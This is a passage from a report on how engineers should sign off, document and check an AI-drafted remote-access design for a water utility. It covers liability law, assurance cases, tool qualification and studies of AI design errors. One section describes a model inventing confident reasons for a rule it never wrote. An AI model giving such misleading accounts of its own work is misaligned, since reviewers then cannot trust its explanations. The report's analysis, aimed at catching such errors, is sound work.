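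The interviews help clarify which part of the responsibility falls on the signer. Legal and insurance professionals said that liability arises when a firm relies on AI output without reasonable professional care. Participants generally advised firms to document the engineering judgement, including which assumptions the engineer accepted or rejected, and saw less need to record every exchange with the AI. North Carolina's guidelines call for fuller records. A couple of participants also reported that some infrastructure owners now put AI clauses in engineering contracts, covering matters such as disclosure, confidentiality and approval.

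A sensible division for the utility would look like this:

| Party | Should answer for | Should not be able to pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Signer | The technical judgement and the checks the signature describes | A check the signer claimed but didn't make |
| Employer (the utility) | Choosing a competent signer, providing time and evidence, accepting the residual risk | The decision to have remote access at all |
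| AI vendor | Whether the tool performs as the vendor described; disclosure of its known limits | Defects that a customer couldn't have found |
| Integrator | Whether the installed system matches the approved design | Changes it made during installation without telling the signer |

Contracts can set out most of this between the companies, but they can't determine what an injured member of the public may claim. In the EU, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for death, injury and some damage to property and data, without proof of carelessness. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the new directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive continues to cover earlier products.

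The new Directive counts software as a product, whether stored on a device or used over the internet, and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. It does not count information as a product, and Recital 13 lists media files, e-books and bare source code as examples. It also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

For an AI-generated design, this means the AI system is a product but the plan it writes probably isn't. An injured resident could argue that the system was defective because it generated a dangerous plan. The vendor could reply that the harm came from people who acted on a text, and that it had warned them to check the output. A court must consider a product's presentation and instructions when deciding whether it is defective, so the warning could count. The Directive does not settle this argument, so courts will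 have to.

A company that sells the gateway under its own name, with the firewall rules already loaded, is a manufacturer under the Directive. Courts must consider relevant safety requirements, including those for cybersecurity. An integrator that only provides a service falls outside the Directive, but one that substantially modifies another manufacturer's product outside that manufacturer's control and puts it into service counts as a manufacturer.

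The utility may be more exposed than either company, because Recital 16 lists water as a product. If an attacker used the backup server's path to run the pumps and send unsafe water into the mains, a resident who fell ill could probably claim against the utility as the water's producer. The attacker's part in the harm would not reduce what the utility owed, and no contract could limit the resident's claim. Economic loss alone, such as a café's lost sales on a day without water, would not support a claim.

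The utility couldn't claim for its own ruined pumps under the Directive, because only natural persons can claim and the Directive excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes. After compensating a resident, it could seek repayment from another company that was also liable under the Directive. Otherwise it would have to rely on its contracts and national law. An engineer who signs as an employee is not a manufacturer, so this form of liability falls on the companies.

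*The New EU Product Liability Directive* (Matheson, 2026) reported on 4 December that Ireland had not yet published a draft of its law implementing the directive. The EU also has no common rules for claims based on fault in the use of AI. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, and *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers disagree about reviving such rules.

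Italy has gone further on its own. Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework* describes a decree, in force since 30 September 2026, that gives people harmed by an AI system a rebuttable presumption of causation and a direct claim against liability insurers. The decree also makes it a crime to omit mandatory human oversight measures for high-risk AI where the omission endangers life or safety. The utility's drafting tool is unlikely to be high-risk, so the offence would probably not cover it.

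The EU Directive does not apply in Great Britain. According to Mondaq's *Will Great Britain Follow The EU With Reform Of Product Liability Law?*, the Law Commission, which recommends law reform in England and Wales, provisionally proposed in October 2026 that software and AI systems should count as products there too.

### When the signer only absorbs the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) gives a reason to distrust human sign-off. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish uses "moral crumple zone" for a person who protects an automated system by absorbing the blame when it fails, despite having had limited control over it.

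One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a key tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the emergency pumps. Early news coverage blamed human error, although managers had ignored recurring filter problems and the design of the control room had misled the operators. The operators had the power to override the system and used it, but they lacked correct information.

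A signer who receives a finished AI-generated design and a deadline is in a similar position. They can't tell why the model chose each connection, they may not have the equipment inventory, and refusing would delay a project that everyone else wants. If an attacker later gets through, the organisation can show that the signer approved the design.

The usual argument for having a named person sign, with the power to refuse, is that they behave differently from an anonymous reviewer. Their licence or job is at stake, so they ask harder questions, and the people preparing the design expect them. Companies that send AI-assisted changes to senior engineers for approval, as Amazon has done, rely on some version of this idea.

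Case 24-2 counts against the strong form of that reply. Engineer A had a name on the work, a licence to lose and the right to reject the plans, but still only skimmed them. The same incentives applied to the report, which A checked well. The client found the missing safety features. The board was still right to blame A, who was not a moral crumple zone, having chosen the tool, understood the subject and been able to check the plans. The board acknowledged that A was working in a "compromised manner" without the retired mentor, and an employer who leaves such a gap unfilled should share the responsibility.

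In the Linux case, responsibility matches control more closely, because a contributor who doesn't understand a piece of AI-generated code can choose not to submit it. But according to the same documentation, maintainers waste too much time on unverified reports and untested fixes, so making a human responsible for each submission evidently hasn't made everyone check what they submit. The project therefore also asks for evidence, such as a demonstration that a bug is real and a plain statement of anything the AI assistant could not build or test.

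Elish's objection is decisive when the signer arrives after the design is finished and sees only the final document. It is much weaker when the signer set the requirements, has the evidence and can stop the project. Even then, the fact that A skimmed plans is a reason to have someone else check the work. EU law also offers limited protection against shifting blame. The manufacturer of a defective product can't reduce an injured person's compensation by pointing to a third party's omission, such as a flaw that the signer missed. The Directive doesn't protect the signer's job or licence, so the employer should promise in writing not to penalise the signer for refusing to sign.

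### A signature statement for the water utility

"Reviewed and approved" tells a later reader almost nothing. Suppose the utility's control systems engineer has reworked the AI draft and corrected its three flaws. The engineer could sign this statement, adding a name, qualifications and the date:

> I approve version 3 of the remote maintenance access design for installation. I am competent in both control systems and network security, and I had the authority to reject this design. An AI system wrote version 1 before I joined the project. I wrote the access requirements myself and used version 1 only as a proposal. The project file identifies the AI system and contains the prompts, the input documents and my changes. I examined every rule that allows traffic into the pump-controller network, and I can explain why each one is necessary. I removed a rule that let the office backup server connect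 directly to the controllers. I confirmed from the manufacturer's manuals that the controllers do not support certificates, so I moved certificate checks to the gateway. I added an emergency access procedure for gateway failures, and the night operators have rehearsed it. I relied on the maintenance team's equipment inventory and checked a sample of it on site. I did not examine the gateway vendor's source code. This approval does not confirm that the installed firewall matches the design. The integrator must demonstrate that to me before any vendor connects. The general manager decided that the utility should have remote access and has accepted the residual risk in a separate document. My approval ends after 12 months, or earlier if any person or AI agent changes which machines can reach the pump controllers.

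Each claim about a check is specific enough for someone to prove it false, which gives the engineer a reason to make the check before signing. The limits matter just as much to the engineer, because if the inventory turns out to be wrong or the integrator opens an extra port, the statement shows what the engineer relied on and who had to verify the rest. In the EU version of the case, the management body would also approve the plan, and its members could see from the statement which technical questions someone had already answered.

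## Setting the evidence a generated design must supply

The engineer's signature statement refers to access requirements, an equipment inventory and a project file, but the AI draft came with none of these. A reader with only the draft can check whether its architecture and firewall rules agree with each other, but not whether they fit the utility. The signer should therefore list the evidence the design needs before reading it, and send the draft back if anything is missing, because checking for missing items takes minutes and reading the architecture properly may take days.

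### What to ask for

| Item | What the utility's file should contain | What it lets the reviewer detect |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The version, the networks and equipment covered, and what the design leaves out, such as the vendors' own laptops | Parts of the system that everyone thinks someone else has designed |
| Assumptions and their sources | Each fact the design depends on, with a manual, inventory or named person behind it | Facts the model invented or took from a different product, as in flaw (b), the certificates |
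| Threat model | Who could attack, what could fail, and how, including a gateway outage | Attacks and failures nobody considered, as in flaw (c), the missing emergency access |
| Traceability | A link from each threat to a requirement, a control and a test, and back again | Threats without a control, and rules without a reason |
| Rejected alternatives | One-way alarms and on-site maintenance, with the reason for rejecting each | Choices that nobody made, such as having remote access at all |
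| Residual risks | What can still go wrong, how serious it would be, and who must accept it | Risks the general manager would otherwise accept without knowing |
| Provenance record | The model and version, inputs, prompts, dates and human edits | Outdated inputs, and passages no person has worked on |

A language model can write all seven items and make them look complete, so each one needs something from outside the draft that a reviewer can check. For the certificates, a language model might cite a real manual for a newer controller in the same product range. The reviewer would catch this by comparing the manual's model number with the label on the controller. Likewise, the manager can confirm the reason in "on-site maintenance rejected because the nearest vendor technician is three hours away" but not in "rejected as less efficient".

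The provenance record matters because the finished document may not show how much thought went into it. In *The Competence Shadow*, Siddique (2026) describes two tables listing how the parts of a system could fail. For one, engineers did the analysis and used AI to format the results. For the other, an AI system produced the list of failures and the engineers accepted it without looking for more. The tables can be identical, so an assessor has to ask how the organisation produced them.

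Recording the model's version is harder when the tool runs on someone else's servers. A draft amendment to the European railway software standard EN 50716, which appears on iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* page, covers tools that rely on evolving models, data sets or outside services. It recommends recording their versions and considering local copies in case the tool changes or disappears. If the utility's manager used a public chatbot, the record may contain little more than a product name and a date. The utility should then at least keep the prompts and the original output, because it may not be able to generate the same draft again.

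### One branch of an assurance case

The signer also needs to know whether all this evidence supports the claims made for the design. An assurance case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably secure or safe for a stated use. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes its three parts. A claim is a true-or-false statement, evidence is concrete facts such as test results or specifications, and the argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. A large claim usually rests on several smaller ones, so the case forms a tree. Safety-critical industries have used assurance cases for more than fifty years.

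One branch for the utility could start from the claim that vendors working remotely reach the pump controllers only through the gateway. The claim doesn't cover a vendor's technician who visits the pumping station. The argument is that a remote vendor needs some path into the pump-controller network, so the claim holds if the utility lists every path and shows that vendors can use only the one through the gateway.

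| Sub-claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The list of paths into the pump-controller network is complete | An inventory checked on site, including a search for modems and wireless links | A forgotten modem in a control cabinet |
| The firewall accepts connections to the controllers only from the gateway and two named control-room machines | The approved rule table; a log of blocked connection attempts from other machines | The rule for the backup server |
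| Vendors can't log in remotely to those two control-room machines | The account list; a log of refused logins | An operator password that a vendor's technician knows |
| The emergency procedure opens no other remote path | The written procedure; a record of the rehearsal | A step that tells operators to plug in a modem |

The AI draft contained both the main claim and flaw (a). The contradiction between them is easy to miss because the backup server's rule doesn't mention vendors. The second sub-claim makes it obvious by listing every machine that may connect.

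Yu and colleagues describe two kinds of "defeater" that a reviewer can look for. A rebutting defeater is a supported counter-argument. The backup server's rule is one because it shows that the second sub-claim is false. An undercutting defeater is an additional fact that challenges the argument in another way, such as by weakening its evidence. Suppose the engineer tested the firewall from an ordinary office laptop. The log would show that the firewall blocked the laptop, but the firewall might still accept the backup server's address, so the log wouldn't establish the sub-claim even if the sub-claim were true.

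Some of this evidence can't exist before installation. Goal Structuring Notation, the most widely used way to draw assurance cases, has a symbol for parts that aren't fully developed yet. The engineer could approve the design with the second and third sub-claims marked this way, on condition that the integrator supplies the logs before any vendor connects.

Assurance cases can also grow too large to review well. Yu and colleagues mention that one for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents. Reviewers of very large cases may check the presentation instead of the argument. A small utility can limit its case to one branch for each promise whose failure would put the pumps at risk.

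### Where the link from threat to rule breaks

The weakest link in a trace tends to be the one between a security goal and the rule that enforces it. *A Cross-Domain TARA-to-NAC Rule Mapping Methodology* (Medam and Quinelato, 2026) examines this problem in the car industry. Under ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles, a threat analysis and risk assessment leads to a set of cybersecurity goals, but the standard doesn't require anyone to show which rule on which device meets each goal. A company can therefore have a thorough risk assessment and a working firewall without being able to explain why a particular firewall rule exists.

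Their main example is a car factory's network, which resembles the utility's. Outside suppliers connect remotely, and some old controllers accept commands from any sender. The analysis produced 37 threats and 24 goals. Medam and Quinelato deferred 11 goals to later work and turned 11 of the remaining 13 into 23 network access rules. They listed the other two as unmapped and gave reasons. One of these concerned which manufacturing records a supplier may read. A network rule can't control that, so an application or data store has to.

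For each goal, their method identifies what needs protection, who might try to reach it, and whether a decision on the network can enforce the goal. The analyst then places a rule at a specific point on the path. Three checks follow:

1. Every rule must trace back to a goal and a threat.
2. Every goal in scope must lead to a rule, or appear on a list of unmapped goals with a reason.
3. Every type of request must have a default that blocks or quarantines anything the rules don't recognise.

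The old controllers can't verify who sends a command, so Medam and Quinelato moved that check to the path in front of the controllers. The utility's engineer fixed the certificate problem the same way, by moving the check to the gateway. But the factory example has a second control, which lets suppliers read values from the controllers and blocks commands that change them. The utility probably can't block all such commands, because its vendors may need to update the pumps' programs. It still has to decide which commands each vendor may send, which the draft's central rule about the gateway doesn't specify.

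These checks might not have caught flaw (a). A model could easily link the backup server's rule to a real threat, such as losing the controllers' programs, and the rule would pass the first check. The problem would show up only if the utility also had a goal of keeping office machines away from the controllers, because the two goals would then require opposite actions for the same connection. In that case, the method keeps the stricter action and records the conflict.

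The second check reveals flaw (c) only if the threat model includes a gateway outage, in which case it shows that no control deals with the outage. Otherwise, every threat in the file can have a control and a test while staff still have no safe way in when the gateway fails.

Medam and Quinelato also require each set of access rules to carry the version number of the goals from which the analyst derived it. If that number differs from the current version of the goals, the new rules stay out of service until someone reconciles the two. They found no equivalent requirement in the standards they searched, though their search wasn't exhaustive. The requirement would be especially useful at a utility where an AI system can regenerate a threat model or a rule table in minutes, because one could easily change without the other.

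The study is a desk exercise in which Medam and Quinelato derived the rules by hand, deployed none of them and didn't rate how feasible each attack was. It shows that an analyst can trace a network of this kind, but not that the rules would stop an attacker. They leave the comparison between the rule table and the installed configuration to other tools, so the utility has to add the tests itself. They cite Navarra and colleagues, who used language models to derive firewall rules for the network inside a vehicle, where every rule sits at a single gateway. If a utility automates the trace this way, a person still needs to check its links against the actual equipment.

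### Can the utility trust the tool instead?

Engineers rarely inspect all of a compiler's output. In safety-critical work, they can justify relying on such a tool through tool qualification, a documented demonstration that the tool is dependable enough for a particular use. *A Concept for a Qualifiable (Meta)-Modeling Framework Deployable in Systems and Tools* (2021) describes the usual arrangement. The requirements depend on how engineers use the tool and how much safety depends on it. The user is fully responsible for the qualification, which covers only one specific application. The supplier can help by providing a kit with the tool's requirements, instructions, error messages and test reports.

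| Standard | How it classifies a tool | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508-3, general functional safety | T1 tools can't affect the running software, such as a text editor; T2 tools test or verify it and could miss an error; T3 tools produce output that contributes to it, such as a compiler | T3 tools need the most evidence |
| ISO 26262-8, road vehicles | By whether a tool error could introduce or miss a fault, and how likely the development process is to catch that error | The lowest of three tool confidence levels needs no qualification |
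| DO-330, aviation | Five levels, based on the tool's role and how critical the software is | The highest levels require development work comparable to that for flight software |

None of these standards requires the utility to qualify a model that drafts its network plan, but their logic helps show what claiming to trust such a model would involve. A model that writes firewall rules most resembles a T3 tool, while one that checks an engineer's rules for errors resembles a T2 tool. The draft railway amendment notes that AI can appear in all three classes, but it adds no new technical requirements.

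Under ISO 26262-8, a tool needs no qualification, however unreliable it is, if the company using it can show that later checks are very likely to catch its errors. This is awkward for language models because the company then depends entirely on those checks. A human reviewer would do much of the checking of an AI-generated design, and the checks would have to cover what the design omits as well as what it contains.

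Qualification also depends on a fixed specification, and a drafting model doesn't have one. A compiler's supplier can test it against the definition of a programming language, which determines what a correct program should do. No comparable document defines the correct answer to "design remote access for a water utility", and experts wouldn't agree on one either. Siddique argues that five experienced engineers analysing the same system would produce five different fault trees, which are diagrams of how failures combine to cause an accident.

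AI output is also hard to repeat. In the presentation *AI-Based Tooling*, Charrier (2026), an engineer at the embedded software company Wind River, points out that AI results are probabilistic and don't fit a qualification process built around predictability. A company can reduce the variation by running a fixed copy of a model with its random settings switched off. This would help an investigator reproduce a draft, but a model that produced the backup server's rule would then produce it every time. A slightly different prompt could still lead to a different design.

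The third problem is that nobody has a reliable list of the ways a model can fail. A compiler's supplier can publish known defects so that engineers can avoid the affected features. Charrier asks whether anyone can even estimate how many false alarms and missed problems an AI tool will produce. Some failures may not count as malfunctions. Siddique notes that current definitions don't treat a plausible but incomplete list of hazards as a malfunction. The missing emergency access is similar, because the tool returned a well-formed design and showed no sign of an error.

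Charrier concludes that a human must stay involved until the qualification standard is updated. Siddique would instead qualify the whole workflow, including how people use the tool.

### The draft specification for AI-based tools

The main attempt to update the rules is ISO/IEC TS 22440-1, a planned technical specification on functional safety and AI. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* project page, it will set requirements for AI inside a safety function, for conventional safety functions that protect a system containing AI, and for AI used to design, develop or verify safety functions. The last category is the closest to the utility's drafting tool, although the specification covers functional safety, not network security. An earlier technical report, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), also covers AI as a design tool.

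Annex C of the new specification covers how to classify and qualify AI-based tools. Siddique, citing a 2026 committee draft, criticises its approach. He says it treats each AI output as correct or incorrect and then addresses whether people can catch the errors, but does not account for how a convincing but incomplete output can make a reviewer worse at noticing what is missing.

The specification was still a draft in June 2026, according to ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), slides from a workshop on using Linux in safety-critical systems. The project began in May 2024, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* entry for Part 1. ISO/IEC also records that the comment period for the committee draft of Part 3, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026. In a conference abstract, exida, which certifies safety equipment, says the work is taking longer than expected and raises the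 possibility that crucial methods are still missing.

Other sectors don't yet fill the gap. The car industry's ISO/PAS 8800 gives no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI methods, according to BSI's *Road vehicles safety and artificial intelligence*. If a vendor tells the utility that its drafting tool is "qualified under TS 22440", the utility should ask which draft the vendor used, who assessed the tool, and for what application.

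### The model's own explanation

A signer could also ask the model why its design is sound, for example why the backup server connects directly to the controllers. The answer might be that regular copies of the controllers' programs let the utility recover quickly after a failure or an attack. That is a good reason to have backups, but it doesn't explain why an office machine should make them when one in the control room could do the same job.

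The answer also doesn't show why the model generated the rule, because the model may have come up with the reason only when asked. The engineer can test this by adding a new rule to a copy of the draft and asking the model why it included that rule. If the model confidently gives a security reason for a rule it never wrote, its explanations of the other rules are no more trustworthy. A list of rejected alternatives has the same weakness if the model writes it only after finishing the architecture, because the model can choose alternatives that make the finished design look better.

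Some models write out their reasoning before they give an answer. This text belongs in the provenance record because it comes before the design. But it can still omit something that influenced the result, or contain careful reasoning based on a false claim about the controllers.

Human designers invent reasons for their choices afterwards too. An engineer who planned a network three years ago may give a neater account than the facts support, but the utility can check that account against emails, quotations and meeting notes from the time.

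A model's explanation is most useful as a list of things to check. In an assurance case, the explanation can suggest an argument, but the evidence has to come from another source, such as the manufacturer's manual for flaw (b).

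## Where generated designs fall short

A signer rarely has time to check all the evidence equally closely, so it helps to know which errors are most likely in an AI-generated design. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 looked for such errors by comparing AI output with experts' work, asking experts to rate it, or testing it. Their results seem to contradict each other. In one study, nearly half of what a model stated about common software was wrong. In another, an AI system's analysis of how attackers could break into cars scored higher than analyses by security professionals.

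The studies cover different tasks, and none concerns a water utility, so their numbers can't be combined into a general error rate. The studies are more useful as a guide to the kinds of error a signer should expect: false facts, omissions, unstated assumptions, familiar patterns in the wrong place, and untestable requirements.

### False facts about products

*Assistants, Not Architects* (Sahu, Bothra and colleagues, April 2026), a study of networked systems, offers the most direct comparison between a model's work and a human expert's. The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from late 2025, to describe 11 software systems that run and connect the parts of large online applications, and five hardware systems, including servers, graphics processors, switches and routers. The prompt asked what each system achieves, what it needs and what limits its use, with a verifiable reference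 for every statement. A human expert also described each system, and the researchers compared the two descriptions property by property.

| Result for the 11 software systems | What it means | Number of properties |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed | The model and the expert gave the same property | 11 |
| Wrong | The model gave an incorrect property | 20 |
| Correct addition | The model gave a correct property that the expert had left out | 14 |
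| Missing | The expert gave a property that the model had left out | 22 |

The model stated 45 properties and got 20 of them (44%) wrong, although the paper puts the failure rate at 43%. The expert listed at least 33 properties, and the model matched only 11 of them. The model also stated 14 correct properties that the expert had not listed, so the expert's list was incomplete too, and a second expert would probably have written a different one.

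Gemini's errors were unevenly spread. It made no mistakes on Docker, a widely used program for running software in isolated packages. For Linkerd, which manages traffic between an application's services, Gemini matched one of the expert's properties and added two correct ones, but got three wrong and missed five.

Many of the wrong statements came with a reference. For example, Gemini stated that Linkerd and Docker can't work together, because it had found a report of an obscure conflict between one version of each. It also stated that a tool for adjusting capacity to demand works only with Kubernetes, a system for managing many such packages at once, but the tool also works with an alternative called Knative, which was named in the prompt. Sahu and colleagues checked the references behind the incorrect statements and found poor sources or sources with only part of the information. A reviewer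 who only confirms that a cited page exists would miss errors like these.

Gemini reproduced the expert's descriptions of the hardware almost perfectly, though five systems are a small sample. Sahu and colleagues attribute the contrast with software to where the information is found. Facts about software are scattered across blogs, forums and social media posts, which may be incomplete, contradictory or out of date, while a switch usually has a manufacturer's specification sheet that lists its ports, speeds and functions. The kind of fact probably matters too, since the number of ports on a switch is fixed, but the compatibility of two programs can change with every new version.

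The researchers' remedy is Kepler, a program that chooses components with a constraint solver instead of a language model. Experts record what each product needs and what it conflicts with, and a language model may help them draft these rules. The solver searches for combinations that satisfy every rule and selects among them according to the architect's priorities. If the architect's preferred component doesn't fit, Kepler lists the rules that conflict. In one test, it rejected the highest-ranked method of spreading network traffic because no available machine supported both that method and another required component.

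A similar solver could catch flaw (b) at the water utility. It would need one rule stating that the draft requires the pump controllers to check certificates, and another stating that they can't. Somebody would still have to discover that limitation and record it correctly. Kepler also treats the network layout as fixed, so it wouldn't propose replacing the vendor gateway with a one-way link.

### Better results from detailed inputs

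DefenseWeaver, an AI system for analysing threats to cars, did much better when compared with experts. It draws attack trees, diagrams that start from an attacker's goal and branch into the steps that could achieve it (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security*). The system runs on GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model much older than the one Sahu and colleagues tested.

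The system starts from a detailed description of the equipment, including chips, software versions, debugging ports and connections. In the car tests, the manufacturers supplied these details. The user then specifies the attacker's goal, the possible entry points and the target component. From there, the analysis has four steps:

1. Ordinary software traces every route from the entry points to the target and drops components that aren't on any route.
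2. The software cuts each route into small pieces, each consisting of one component and its connections. The language model proposes attacks on each piece separately.
3. A second instance of the model joins the pieces into a tree and sends back any that don't fit together.
4. A third instance scores how feasible each attack is and how much harm it could do.

Yang and colleagues also trained the model further on more than 1,000 parts of attack trees that experts had vetted. They rejected the simpler approach of asking a model for the whole tree at once, because the number of possible attacks grows too quickly.

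For the comparison, seven security professionals drew their own attack trees for six systems: four car components, a drone and a ship's electronic chart display. They averaged about 36 minutes per tree, while DefenseWeaver took less than half a minute. The same seven people then scored the trees from 1 to 4 on five measures.

| Measure | DefenseWeaver | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Logical soundness | 3.62 | 3.43 |
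| Lack of repetition | 3.67 | 3.70 |
| Unexpected attacks | 2.73 | 1.33 |
| Level of detail | 3.88 | 2.74 |
| Fit with the actual equipment | 3.71 | 2.58 |

The difference most relevant to the utility is how well the results fit the equipment. Two of the cars had the same layout around the unit that controls the doors, but one had outdated encryption software on its gateway and the other had an exposed debugging port. DefenseWeaver produced a different attack for each car. Human experts also made omissions and factual errors. Some treated the two cars too similarly and missed the port, and some included components that didn't exist.

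The scores warrant some caution. Yang and colleagues write that their system matched or beat the experts on every measure in all six cases, but their detailed table shows the experts ahead on lack of repetition in three of them. No reviewer scored their own trees, but all seven had drawn rival ones, and Yang and colleagues don't mention hiding which trees came from the AI system. More importantly, none of the five measures counts the attacks that a tree missed, so a tree could score highly for its unexpected attacks and still leave out an obvious one.

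The penetration tests, in which testers tried the attacks on real cars, are stronger evidence because an attack's success doesn't depend on a reviewer's opinion. The testers used the trees for the four car components as guides and reported 11 confirmed attack paths, and the manufacturers and suppliers have since fixed the problems. In one attack, the testers installed altered software by intercepting an update. In another, they unlocked a car after its owner had walked away. Two of the 11 are less impressive because the testers connected to a chip's debugging port but its protection stopped them from reading the software. Yang and colleagues also note that the trees are high-level guides that may not match the real attacks in every detail. They didn't run such tests on the drone or the ship. Instead, they compared those trees with published attacks, some of which GPT-4 may have seen in training.

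The results suggest that detailed inputs matter more than a newer model, but they don't prove it, because the two studies set different tasks. Gemini had to find facts about products online, whereas DefenseWeaver received a description of the actual equipment and worked on one small part at a time. Errors are also more serious in a network plan, where a false fact can end up in the working network, than in an attack tree, where a false attack wastes a few hours of a tester's time. An AI system that is good at suggesting attacks on the utility's gateway may therefore be a poor choice for designing it.

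### What the request leaves out

A model can also produce exactly what the user asked for but omit protections that the user took for granted. *HardSecBench* (Chen, Shuai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 924 programming tasks for chips and for firmware, the software built into devices. Each task has functional requirements, which describe what the code must do, and security requirements, which describe the protections it needs. The models received only the functional requirements. Automated tests then ran the code and checked it against both sets.

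Of the 18 models, Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the highest scores on a single attempt. Its code passed 93.93% of the functional requirements but only 42.51% of the security requirements. GPT-5.1 passed 91.68% and 40.02%, and Claude Opus 4.5 passed 91.72% and 37.45%. In a second setting, another AI system helped each model correct functional faults over up to five rounds. This raised Gemini's functional score to 97.71%, but its security score reached only 46.11%.

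One of the paper's examples is close to flaw (a). Software may write a certain chip setting only once, after which a lock should block further changes. The generated code enforces the lock on the normal route, but a second interface can also write to the setting, and its code never checks the lock. The ordinary read and write tests all pass. Similarly, the utility's draft makes vendors use the gateway on the expected route, but the backup server's connection bypasses the gateway.

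Chen and colleagues found that even a general reminder about security in the prompt noticeably improved the results. The models could therefore have included some of the missing protections, but left them out because the prompt didn't mention security. A manager who asks only for "remote maintenance access" should expect similar omissions, and can reduce the risk by listing security requirements.

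These tests measure implementation, so they are only indirect evidence about designs. Chen and colleagues also didn't test human programmers, who might omit some of the same protections if given only functional requirements. AI agents running on Gemini 3 Pro Preview built the tasks and the reference solutions, which may have favoured that model. Human experts did check a random sample of 100 tasks and found them largely sound.

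An omission can also start with the people who set the goals. In *Using LLMs to Elicit Security Requirements for Service-Oriented Cyber Ranges*, Takaronis, Kollarou and colleagues (2026) asked five models for security requirements for a cyber range, a platform where people practise attacking and defending computer systems. In April 2026, they gave Kimi K2.5, Sonar, Grok 4.1, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro the same seven security objectives, eight sets of stakeholder needs and platform outline. The models produced 84 requirements in total, which the researchers merged by hand into 27.

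Kimi K2.5 proposed a requirement that the platform be available when people need it. The researchers discarded it because none of their seven objectives mentioned availability. That may be reasonable for a training platform, but at a waterworks the same decision would produce flaw (c), since emergency access is an availability requirement. Traceability helps remove rules that serve no purpose, but here it led the researchers to remove a requirement because the goals were incomplete. Before deleting a requirement that traces to no goal, the utility's engineer should ask whether a goal is missing.

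Asking several models helped fill other gaps. All five proposed the core protections, such as encryption, access control and keeping teams' exercises separate. But nine of the final 27 requirements came from only one model each, including four from Gemini on topics such as software updates and the storage of passwords and keys. The researchers would have missed all nine if they had used only Grok.

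DefenseWeaver similarly depends on its users, because it analyses only the threat scenarios they enter. If the utility's staff described an attacker trying to start the pumps, the resulting tree could be excellent and still not cover a gateway that fails on its own. Yang and colleagues hope to generate the scenarios automatically.

A model sometimes fills a gap in a request with its own assumption. Sahu and colleagues asked ChatGPT and Gemini to choose the software for running a hotel booking application made up of 18 services, with easy deployment as the main goal. The results were similar, so they discuss ChatGPT's. It proposed running some services on Kubernetes and the rest on Knative, which suits programs that run only when needed. The architect hadn't asked for this arrangement, but the application's documentation mentioned it. Anyone who accepted the proposal would have had to maintain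 two systems.

The utility's draft contains a larger assumption of this kind, that vendors need a two-way connection to the controllers. Such an assumption is hard to catch because every later part of the design is consistent with it.

### Familiar patterns in the wrong place

The hotel application also showed how strongly examples in documentation can influence a model. ChatGPT chose Docker to run the software packages, as the application's documentation recommended. Kubernetes had since dropped direct support for Docker, so this choice made deployment harder, although easy deployment was the main goal. When Sahu and colleagues made speed the main goal instead, ChatGPT changed how the design managed traffic between services but kept Docker, an effect they call "stickiness".

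The researchers tested one difference by running the application on ten machines. The traffic manager in ChatGPT's original design was slower than both of the options Kepler selected for the two goals. This supports their criticism of that choice, but the setup of the overall comparison favours Kepler because the researchers' own experts wrote its rules. Kepler also chose from a prepared list, while ChatGPT could choose from any product. The researchers acknowledge that an expert could improve ChatGPT's design with follow-up prompts, provided the expert recognised what was wrong with it.

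Other errors apply a genuine security measure to the wrong problem. *Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models* (Siddiq, Sekerak and colleagues, 2025) lists 51 recurring misconceptions from the weaker answers of five models. For example, some answers presented HTTPS as a defence against cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run hostile code in a visitor's browser. HTTPS encrypts the connection to the website, which doesn't help because the hostile code arrives over that connection. In another case, users could open other people's records by changing an identifier in a web request. The proposed fix changed the type of request but still didn't check whether the user was allowed to see the record.

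Because Siddiq and colleagues built this list from low-scoring answers, it shows what can go wrong but not how often. Many of the misconceptions resemble those of students, but some, such as inventing a type of attack that doesn't exist, are less common in people.

Adding more examples to the prompt can make this problem worse. Yang and colleagues tried giving DefenseWeaver similar past analyses while it built its trees. Some of these analyses came from incompatible systems, so steps for one operating system could appear in the analysis of another. They therefore trained the model on expert examples beforehand and used retrieved cases only for scoring. A utility that pastes an old design into the prompt takes the same risk. If the old design came from a plant with newer controllers, its certificate checks could easily end up in the new design.

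Flaw (a) may have a similar origin. A central backup server that connects to every machine is normal and sensible in an office network, but dangerous when one of those machines controls a pump.

### Requirements that nobody can test

Takaronis and colleagues asked five cybersecurity experts, with 5 to 20 years of experience, to judge the 27 merged requirements. Each expert rated every requirement, giving 135 ratings per question.

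| Question | Positive ratings out of 135 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Is it necessary? | 133 | 98.5% |
| Is it clear? | 118 | 87.4% |
| Is it complete? | 115 | 85.2% |
| Is it feasible? | 106 | 78.5% |
| Is it testable? | 60 | 44.4% |

The experts would have rejected a requirement outright in only one of the 135 ratings, but in more than half they didn't indicate that the requirement could be tested. Wording in the final set helps to explain this. One requirement calls for cryptographic protection "where appropriate", and another for logs that can't be altered "where feasible". A tester can't show that a system fails such a requirement, because the system's owner can always reply that the protection wasn't appropriate or feasible.

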